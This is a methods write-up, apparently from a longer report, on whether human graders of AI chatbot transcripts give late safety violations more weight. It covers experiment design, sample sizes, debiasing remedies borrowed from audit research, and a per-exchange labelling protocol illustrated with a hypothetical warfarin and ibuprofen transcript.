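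A single slope can miss a curve that is high at both ends. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* uses a formula with separate terms for primacy and recency:

w(i) = [1 − (1 − pⁱ)(1 − r^(N−i+1))](1 − η) + η

Here p sets the strength of primacy, r sets the strength of recency, N is the number of items and η is the smallest weight any item can have. With N = 10 exchanges, p = 0.2, r = 0.6 and η = 0.2, the first exchange gets a weight of 0.36, the fifth 0.24 and the last 0.68, before scaling the weights to add up to 1.

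To detect a worst-moment pattern, researchers can add the highest severity in the transcript as another predictor. If it predicts the verdict well and the position coefficients shrink towards zero, graders are reacting to the worst exchange wherever it falls. This comparison needs transcripts with several violations of different severities. When a transcript contains only one violation, the highest severity equals the total, so researchers cannot tell which of the two graders are reacting to.

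The worst moment in a transcript may also affect the grade more when it comes near the end. In *Peak-at-end rule*, people who estimated an average gave extreme items less weight when those items came early and more when they came late. If graders do the same, severe violations will show a stronger recency effect than mild ones. To allow for this, the regression should let the effect of the highest severity depend on where it occurs in the transcript.

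### How many verdicts the experiment needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fail rate of 80% for late violations (p₁) and 65% for middle ones (p₂). They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of verdicts in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates, 0.725. The result is about 138 verdicts per group, or 414 with a third group for early violations. If late violations are compared with both early and middle ones, a stricter level of 2.5% for each comparison raises the number to about 168 per group. Halving the difference, to 80% against 72.5%, raises it to about 505 at the original level.

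These figures assume that every verdict is independent, as if each grader read one transcript and no two graders read the same one. In practice, a strict grader will fail many transcripts, and some conversations will be hard for everyone. A common correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of verdicts per grader and ρ is the correlation between verdicts from the same grader. If each grader gives ten verdicts in one group and ρ is 0.05, the requirement rises from 138 to about 200. If five graders also read each transcript and their verdicts correlate at 0.2, adding 4 × 0.2 to the multiplier brings the total to about 310.

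Researchers can recover some of that loss by giving every grader equal numbers of early, middle and late violations, each in a different conversation. A grader's strictness then affects all three positions alike. Van Sassen and colleagues balanced their cases similarly by having each supervisor read three good endings and three bad ones.

### When moving an exchange changes its meaning

The most serious threat to these experiments is that moving an exchange may change its meaning. In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) added faulty steps to correct chains of medical reasoning. The overall quality score, based on an AI judge's ratings, was 0.477 when the faulty steps came after the correct ones and 0.540 when they came before. They suggest that the judge may have given recent steps more weight, or that the late errors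 may have spoiled the conclusion. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would be a bias.

An AI system's answers also depend heavily on the earlier conversation. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had an AI model answer the user's last message in 180 conversations, with and without the preceding turns. In an estimated 44.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 33.8% to 56.1%), the answers differed enough to change what the user might do. Adding a summary of up to 160 words lowered the figure to 30.8%.

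Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between attempts. Another AI model judged the answers, and the sample excluded high-stakes medical questions, self-harm and dangerous requests. We therefore can't use the figure to estimate how often moving an exchange would spoil a safety experiment. But it is a good reason not to assume that an answer written for one point in a conversation will fit another. Even when the wording of the final message gave little sign that it depended on earlier turns, 31.0% of the answers changed materially.

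The safest test material is a violation that a grader can recognise from one exchange. *Catching One in Five* (2026) distinguishes defects visible in a single turn from those that depend on several. In one multi-turn example, a user mentions a dairy allergy and then tells a shopping agent to confirm the order anyway. A grader has to remember that the basket contains dairy to see the danger.

The warfarin transcript has the same problem, because the ibuprofen advice is dangerous only in light of exchange 2. For this experiment, the user should mention that she takes warfarin and ask about ibuprofen in the same message. No other exchange should mention her medicines, and the chatbot should not refer her for a review of them later, since some graders might treat that as a correction.

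Readers who take no part in the grading can then check each version. They should stop reading right after the violation and rate how naturally it follows and how severe it is. The violation is then the last thing they read in every version, so a recency effect in their own ratings won't distort the comparison. Other readers can check the whole transcript for later exchanges that refer to the violation or appear to correct it. If the ratings differ depending on where the violation appears, the researchers should rewrite the conversation or drop it.

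A further check is to move a harmless exchange instead of the violation. If this raises the fail rate, graders are probably reacting to an awkward join. Ghafouri similarly gave AI judges 60 records with meaningless edits, such as a trailing zero on a number.

Agent records are harder to rearrange because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* describes an alternative in which researchers pick a step at random and restart the agent there with an instruction to make a particular error. The record stays coherent, but an early error has more steps in which to cause damage, and everything after it can change. Researchers would need to rescore the severity of the later steps and include it in the regression.

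### Results that would count against recency

If graders fail transcripts with early violations more often than those with middle or late ones, that is evidence of primacy. If they fail every transcript with a severe violation, wherever it falls, but are lenient about mild ones, the worst moment explains their verdicts better than the last moment does. Recency would also lose support if late violations affected verdicts only in conversations where the separate readers had rated those violations as more severe.

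A difference that is not statistically significant does not by itself rule out a recency effect, because a small study can easily miss a real one. Researchers should decide in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then test whether the true difference lies within that margin. Ghafouri set the margin at 5 percentage points for AI judges. Ruling out a small recency effect takes many more verdicts than detecting a large one. If the true fail rate were 72.5% in both positions, a study of graders would need about 1,370 independent verdicts per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, or about 340 per group for a margin of 10 points.

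A null result from ten-exchange transcripts may not hold for longer ones. The belief-adjustment model predicts recency for short, complex series and a shift towards primacy for long ones, but the brightness experiment found primacy in trials of only one or two seconds. Researchers should test the same violations in transcripts of different lengths, such as 10 and 40 exchanges.

Varying whether graders can reread the transcript would help identify the cause of a recency effect, because rereading should mainly reduce an effect that comes from poor memory. The software should record what each grader rereads, because many may never do so.

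Time pressure could strengthen or weaken recency effects, since some hurried graders may jump to the ending while others may read the opening carefully and skim the rest. Under an any-violation rule, a grader can also correctly stop at the first violation, so a short reading time doesn't always mean carelessness. Results from a study that gives everyone unlimited time may not apply well to graders who have a daily quota.

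Testing whether one of these conditions changes the recency effect takes more verdicts than testing for the effect itself. Suppose the fail rates are 80% for late violations and 65% for middle ones when graders cannot scroll back, but 65% for both when they can. Detecting that change would take about 294 independent verdicts in each of four groups, or nearly 1,200 in total. A sensible study would first look for the basic effect under graders' normal working conditions, and vary those conditions only if the effect appears or if a null result might come from recency and primacy cancelling out.

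## Grading protocols that could reduce the effect

Nobody appears to have tested a remedy for recency effects on people who grade AI transcripts. Accounting researchers have tested several on auditors and business students, and other experiments have reduced the influence of an experience's ending on how people judge it. Their results suggest a protocol in which graders label exchanges one by one and a fixed rule combines the labels into a verdict.

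### Remedies tested on auditors and students

Having graders review their own work is one of the easiest remedies. In *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, Ashton and Kennedy (2002) found that staff auditors showed recency when judging whether a company would survive, and that a simple self-review technique eliminated it. Auditors who reviewed their work were also less likely to choose an audit report that contradicted their own judgement. A grader who notes a violation in exchange 4 and then passes the transcript anyway is making a similar mistake.

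Writing down the evidence may also help. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017) describes a 1996 experiment by Cushing and Ahlawat on step-by-step audit judgements. Participants showed a recency effect only when they had nothing to document. Cushing and Ahlawat had predicted this because they expected documentation to make people work harder, pay more attention and remember more of the evidence.

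MBA students stopped showing recency when they had to justify their judgements to someone else, Kennedy reports in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability* (1993). Auditors in the same experiment showed no recency. Kennedy argues that recency comes from saving effort, so a reason to try harder can remove it.

The same requirement did not reduce the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of ignoring what one already knows. So it probably would not help a grader who learns in exchange 9 that the user takes warfarin and must then judge exchange 4 without using that fact. Kennedy suspects that the auditors showed no recency because they were already used to justifying themselves at work. If so, the habit does not always prevent recency, because Koch and colleagues found it in auditors who had longer items to read.

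There is less evidence that paying people for good performance reduces recency effects. According to Pietsch and Messier, Tuttle and colleagues (1997) still found recency in laboratory markets where participants were paid based on their performance. But every participant had this incentive, so the experiment can't show whether recency would have been worse without it.

Graders need to learn the rubric, but teaching it to them is unlikely to remove the recency effect. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, people still showed significant recency after training meant to help them understand the task and assess the evidence. In a 2000 experiment that Pietsch and Messier describe, experience did not reduce recency in accountants who had a lot of information to process.

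Group judgement looks more promising. Ahlawat and Fogarty (2003), in *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments*, found that recency affected individual auditors but was no longer important when groups made the judgement. Groups were also less extreme and more confident. In an earlier experiment, Ahlawat (1999) found recency in individuals but not in groups.

Graders who discuss the evidence can catch early violations that a majority vote would miss. If three graders each independently have a 40% chance of noticing an early violation, as in the earlier example, a majority will usually miss it, but at least one of them will notice it 78% of the time. If that grader can show the others the violation, the group will usually reach the right verdict. However, one grader's false alarm could also persuade the others, and a confident group may be less willing to reconsider.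 Group review also takes at least three times as much reading as using a single grader.

### Breaking an experience into parts

Ariely and Zauberman (2000), in *On the Making of an Experience*, tested whether people judge an experience differently when it is split into parts. They played unpleasant noises to 54 students, who rated how annoying each one was overall, from 0 to 100. The noises had the same total intensity, but some got louder towards the end and others got quieter. Each student heard both continuous noises and noises broken up by 5-second silences. Some students also reported their annoyance throughout each noise by moving a marker on a screen.

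| Condition | Average rating when the noise ended louder | Average rating when it ended quieter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous noise | 81.5 | 51.3 | 30.1 |
| Noise broken up by silences | 74.3 | 58.8 | 15.5 |
| Overall rating only | 79.6 | 52.0 | 27.6 |
| Annoyance reported throughout, then an overall rating | 76.2 | 57.7 | 18.5 |

The silences roughly halved the gap, and reporting annoyance throughout reduced it by about a third. Ariely and Zauberman found the same two effects in a second experiment, in which 120 students watched the value of an investment portfolio change.

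They suggest that once part of an experience is over, people remember how good or bad that part was overall but not how it changed. Suppose people rate an experience halfway between its average and its last value. The sequence 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 then scores 7.75, and the reverse order scores 5.25. If people rate the sequence in three consecutive pairs and average those ratings, the scores are 6.75 and 6.25. If they rate each value separately and average the ratings, both orders score 6.5.

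Other experiments support this. In *Differential partitioning of extended experiences* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2003), dividing an experience into more parts made people weight the parts more equally. Ariely (1998) found that reporting pain continuously also changed how people rated it afterwards. Without continuous reporting, ratings depended mainly on the pain's final intensity and its trend in the second half.

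A transcript is already divided into exchanges, so graders may have some protection against recency effects without a new protocol. Weighting the exchanges more equally is not enough under an any-violation rule, because the worst exchange must decide the verdict.

### Labels instead of a running verdict

These findings suggest the following protocol:

1. The grader reads one exchange at a time and labels it against the rubric as a violation, no violation or unsure.
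2. The grader cites the turns that support each label, including any earlier turn that makes a reply unsafe.
3. After the last exchange, the grader reviews the list of labels and citations and corrects any mistakes.
4. The grader answers separate questions about the transcript as a whole.
5. A second person checks every flagged exchange in context.
6. A stated rule combines the confirmed labels and the answers about the whole transcript into a verdict.

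Clinicians in the study by Mock and colleagues already cited turns, but nobody has tested whether doing so reduces recency.

Labelling each exchange could reduce recency, whereas giving a verdict after each one could increase it. A grader who labels an exchange judges whether that reply breaks the rubric, given the conversation up to that point, while a grader who gives a running verdict judges whether the system seems safe, given everything so far. In the belief-adjustment model, the label corresponds to s(x_k), the grader's evaluation of one exchange, and the running verdict corresponds to S_k, the updated belief. Recency arises when the grader updates the belief, which labelling doesn't require.

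The experiments fit this distinction. Auditors and mock jurors who kept restating an overall opinion showed recency, including the 57 auditors Jensen and colleagues studied. Tubbs and colleagues gave auditors two conflicting items and found recency only when the auditors gave an opinion after each one. Ariely and Zauberman's students rated how annoying a noise was at each moment, rather than how annoying it had been so far, and this reduced the influence of the ending.

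People may also label items correctly even when they combine them badly. After the main task, Koch and colleagues asked their auditors whether each item was good or bad news for the company. The auditors mislabeled only 1.8% of the items in the first experiment and 0.7% in the second, even though the order of the items had affected their estimates. But Koch and colleagues had tested the items beforehand to make sure it was clear which kind of news each one was. Whether a chatbot's reply breaks a rubric is often less obvious.

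Graders who label exchanges may still privately form a running opinion. Tubbs and colleagues found recency with four items even when auditors gave only one opinion. Ariely and Zauberman's students reported their annoyance throughout and still gave overall ratings 18.5 points apart. The rule that combines the labels should keep such an opinion out of the verdict unless it affects the labels.

No rule for combining the grades of individual exchanges can recover a violation that the grader missed. If graders flag 80% of violations in exchange 4 and 90% of those in exchange 10, a rule that fails a transcript for any flagged violation will preserve that 10-point difference.

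Labels for replies after the first violation may be less reliable than those before it. Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) found in *SODA-EVAL* that annotators struggled to judge a chatbot's reply when earlier replies had problems. Every unreliable label affects the score under an averaging rule, but these later labels matter little under an any-violation rule, because one confirmed violation already decides the verdict.

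The software should keep the original labels when graders change them during the review. Researchers can then check whether graders mostly add flags for early violations they had missed or remove flags that were correct. If a reassuring ending makes graders withdraw early flags, the review is making the recency effect worse.

### False alarms under an any-violation rule

Labelling every exchange gives graders more chances to flag something harmless. If a grader wrongly flags a clean exchange with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a clean transcript of n exchanges is

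1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 2% and 30 exchanges, this is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

| False-flag rate per exchange | Clean 10-exchange transcripts flagged | Clean 30-exchange transcripts flagged | Clean 60-exchange transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 70% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 6% | 11% |

To flag no more than 5% of clean 30-exchange transcripts, a grader could wrongly flag only about one exchange in 600. Few people are likely to be that accurate when the rubric requires judgement.

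The errors are probably not independent, since a grader who misreads a harmless joke as a threat may flag several replies to it. If false flags always came in runs of three, the same 2% rate would affect only about 18% of clean 30-exchange transcripts, because the flags would be concentrated in fewer transcripts.

A second human check can remove many of these errors. Suppose an evaluation has 100 transcripts of 30 exchanges each, and 20 of the transcripts contain a single violation. The first grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean exchanges. About 18 unsafe transcripts fail because of a real violation, and about 36 clean ones fail because of a false flag, so roughly two thirds of the failures are wrong. If a second person rejects 90% of the false flags and confirms 95% of the real ones, only about 5 clean transcripts fail, and about 17 unsafe ones still fail correctly.

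The second person needs the earlier exchanges to make this check, because the ibuprofen advice looks ordinary to someone who sees only exchange 4. They should read from the beginning through the flagged exchange and decide before seeing what follows, since a harmless ending could make the violation seem less serious.

This check corrects false alarms but cannot recover violations that the first grader missed. To find those, someone has to reread a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If the missed violations occur mostly early in the transcripts, the evaluation has a recency effect.

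### Taking the minimum or the average

Some rubrics use scores instead of yes-or-no labels. Suppose graders score each reply for safety from 0 (a clear violation) to 1 (safe). In either version of the warfarin transcript, the lowest score is 0 and the average is 0.9. Changing the order of the replies affects neither number, so grading a transcript by its lowest or average score gives the ending no extra weight, as long as the individual scores are accurate.

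Averaging the reply scores hides a single violation among harmless replies, while taking the minimum is much more sensitive to random scoring errors. Suppose every reply deserves 0.9, but graders' scores vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average of 30 scores will nearly always fall between 0.88 and 0.92. The lowest of the 30 will typically be about 0.80, compared with 0.82 for the lowest of ten. Longer transcripts will therefore look slightly less safe under the minimum, even if their replies are equally good.

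Averaging three graders' scores for each exchange, then taking the lowest average, reduces this problem. With 30 exchanges, the lowest average would typically rise to about 0.84. But if one grader gives the ibuprofen advice a 0 and the other two give it a 1, the advice averages 0.67 and may no longer count as a violation. Graders who disagree that much should discuss the exchange before anyone averages their scores.

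A compromise is to give the lowest score a weight of λ and the average a weight of 1 − λ, as Hu, Li and colleagues did to train a chatbot. If any reply scores 0, the transcript can't score above 1 − λ, so it fails whenever the pass mark is higher than that. With λ at 0.5, the warfarin transcript scores 0.45. The average still helps to separate transcripts whose worst replies are equally mild.

For serious violations, using the lowest score or an any-violation rule is easier to defend, provided a second person checks the low scores. An average is better for qualities such as clarity or warmth, where one poor reply shouldn't decide the result.

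### Harm that builds up and corrections that come late

Some harm is visible only across several exchanges. If a chatbot slightly encourages a delusion in each of ten replies, a grader might reasonably give each reply a severity of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, no reply would count as a violation, yet the whole conversation could be dangerous. Omissions pose a similar problem, because never asking about suicidal thoughts is not a failure of any one exchange.

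Graders need a separate question, such as "Did the system cause harm, or fail to do something necessary, in a way that the labels for single exchanges do not show?" Anyone who answers yes should cite the exchanges that form the pattern, or describe what was missing and when it was needed.

If graders are also asked whether the whole transcript shows a harmful pattern, their final impression could bring recency back into the verdict. To limit this, a yes could add a reason to fail the transcript, but a no would not cancel a confirmed violation. A reassuring ending could still make graders overlook a harmful pattern. A second person should check these answers too, since a troubling last exchange might lead a grader to see a pattern that isn't there.

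Graders should answer a separate question about late corrections. They should say whether the system withdrew its unsafe advice, cite the words that did so, and note whether the user had already acted on the advice. The answer can change the verdict under a rule about likely consequences for the user, but under an any-violation rule it is only useful information. This wording also stops graders from treating general politeness or a referral to a doctor as a correction.

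### Seeded transcripts, checklists and reading order

Evaluators could test their graders continuously by mixing transcripts with violations at known positions into the regular grading work. For example, ten graders could each read 20 of these transcripts over several weeks, half with an early violation and half with a late one. If they caught 70% of the early violations and 85% of the late ones, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 4 to 26 percentage points, assuming the verdicts are independent.

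Results for one grader would be much less precise. With only ten transcripts of each kind, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 36 points, so evaluators should not use these results to single out individuals. Evaluators should also include clean transcripts to measure false flags. With a hundred clean transcripts of ten exchanges each, they could estimate a 2% false-flag rate to within about 1 point.

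Seeded transcripts have to resemble the real ones, or graders will recognise them and take more care. Telling graders afterwards which violations they missed might also reduce the recency effect. This feedback differs from the training that failed in 1993, which taught people about the task and how to assess the evidence. Nobody appears to have tested it on graders.

Checklists could help by replacing a general impression with specific questions. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge a checklist for each test case, and the judge agreed with people more than 95% of the time. But the judge scored only the agent's final response, so this result is not evidence about position effects. A checklist also covers only the failures its designers expected, which is another reason to ask about the whole transcript.

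Structured procedures may work poorly when people are in a hurry. Pietsch and Messier describe a 1990 experiment in which a structured audit programme made auditors more effective under low time pressure. As pressure increased, auditors became less effective with or without it. In another experiment, auditors under time pressure skipped some of the items they were meant to test, but only when the risk seemed low. A hurried grader might likewise skim a conversation about office chairs and miss dangerous advice in the middle.

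Changing the reading order is riskier. A grader who reads exchange 10 first may judge earlier replies using information that was not yet available, and one who reads exchange 4 before exchange 2 won't know about the warfarin. The first reading should therefore follow the original order. During the review, half of the graders could check their labels from first to last and the other half from last to first. Each grader could still show a recency effect, but the effects on early and late exchanges might roughly cancel out across the group.

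### Automated graders as second readers

An AI model can also look for violations that people missed. Mendonça and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with five annotators, who rated 100 replies in AI-written dialogues on a scale from 1 to 5. The annotators then saw a list of problems GPT-4 had found in the same replies, but not its scores, and could change their ratings.

Agreement among the annotators, measured as the average correlation between each person's ratings and the group average, rose from 0.75 to 0.86. The correlation between the group average and GPT-4's scores rose from 0.73 to 0.82. Most revisions lowered the rating, and all were to replies in which GPT-4 had found a problem.

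The annotators may have noticed real faults they had overlooked, or they may simply have accepted GPT-4's opinion, and agreement would rise either way. In a separate check of 200 replies, annotators considered GPT-4's findings correct 86% of the time on average, so some of its flags would probably mislead a grader who trusted them completely. Agreement among those annotators was only fair to moderate, with an average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.36.

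Where GPT-4 found nothing, the annotators changed none of their ratings on a second reading, so a violation that both the person and the model miss will probably stay hidden. This is especially likely if both tend to miss violations in the same position.

Automated graders can also have position effects. In the *LALM-as-a-Judge* experiment described earlier, the position of an unsafe turn affected one AI judge about ten times as much as another.

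Evaluators should test an AI model on the seeded transcripts before using its flags. They could also have it judge each exchange separately, with only the earlier part of the conversation as context, so that the ending cannot influence its judgement of earlier exchanges. Graders should finish their own labels before seeing the flags. Otherwise, they might check only the flagged exchanges, and researchers would no longer know what people could find on their own.

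### The protocol applied to the warfarin transcript

In the original version, the grader labels exchanges 1 to 3 as no violation and notes in exchange 2 that the user takes warfarin. The grader labels exchange 4 as a violation and cites exchanges 2 and 4, because the advice about ibuprofen is dangerous only given that the user takes warfarin. The grader flags nothing in exchanges 5 to 10. For the question about corrections, the grader writes that the chatbot referred the user to a doctor but never withdrew its advice about ibuprofen.

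The grader then reviews the list, and a second person reads exchanges 1 to 4 and confirms the violation, so the transcript fails under the any-violation rule. In the mirror version, the grader flags exchange 10 and cites exchanges 2 and 10, the second person reads the whole conversation, and the transcript also fails. Evaluators can choose between this rule and an averaging rule, but either rule gives the same verdict for both orders if graders notice the violation in each.

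The most likely error is that the grader forgets or never notices the warfarin. It may help if the grader keeps a short list of facts about the user, particularly in the mirror version, where seven exchanges separate the warfarin from the dangerous advice. An automated flag could also help catch the mistake.

The time estimates assume that the transcript takes 6 minutes to read once. Mendonça and colleagues estimate that rating 100 replies takes two hours, or 72 seconds each. At that rate, reading and labelling ten exchanges takes 12 minutes. The other times in the table are rough assumptions. Unless stated otherwise, the evidence concerns only whether a step reduces the recency effect.

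| Step | Evidence | Extra time for ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Label each exchange and cite turns | Tested elsewhere, in experiments on rating moments and documenting evidence | 6 minutes |
| Review the labels | Tested elsewhere, as self-review by staff auditors | 1 minute |
| Answer questions about the whole transcript | Untested | 1 minute |
| Have a second person check flags | Untested in this form, but group judgement tested elsewhere | About 2 minutes for a flag in exchange 4, or 6 for one in exchange 10 |
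| Apply a combining rule | Untested | None |
| Ask graders to justify some verdicts | Tested elsewhere, on MBA students | About 10 minutes for each verdict discussed |
| Vary the order of the review | Untested | None |
| Use a checklist | Untested | Included in labelling |
| Show automated flags after the first reading | Tested on graders of chatbot replies, but only for agreement | About 1 minute per flag |
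| Make one transcript in 20 a seeded one | Untested | About 5% more grading |

The first five steps take about 16 minutes for the original version and 20 for the mirror version, compared with 6 minutes for one ordinary reading. Labeling a 60-step agent record at the same pace would take 72 minutes, and probably longer if the tool results were complicated. Teams running large evaluations may have time for the full protocol only on the sample they use to check an AI judge.

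Under an any-violation rule, the grader can save time by stopping when the second person confirms a violation. In the original version, labelling the first four exchanges takes about 5 minutes and the check about 2, so the total is only slightly longer than an ordinary reading. But stopping early leaves no information about later violations or corrections. It also gives tired graders a reason to flag doubtful violations, because they can finish sooner if the second person agrees.

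Evaluators could instead spend the same time on more readers. If one grader has a 65% chance of noticing an early violation, there is an 88% chance that at least one of two independent graders will notice it, and two ordinary readings take only 12 minutes. The gain would be smaller if both graders tended to miss the same violations. A fair test should compare the protocol with extra readers and with single graders who get the same 16 to 20 minutes but no labels. Several of the successful remedies may have worked by making people try harder, so the extra time alone could account for some of the benefit.
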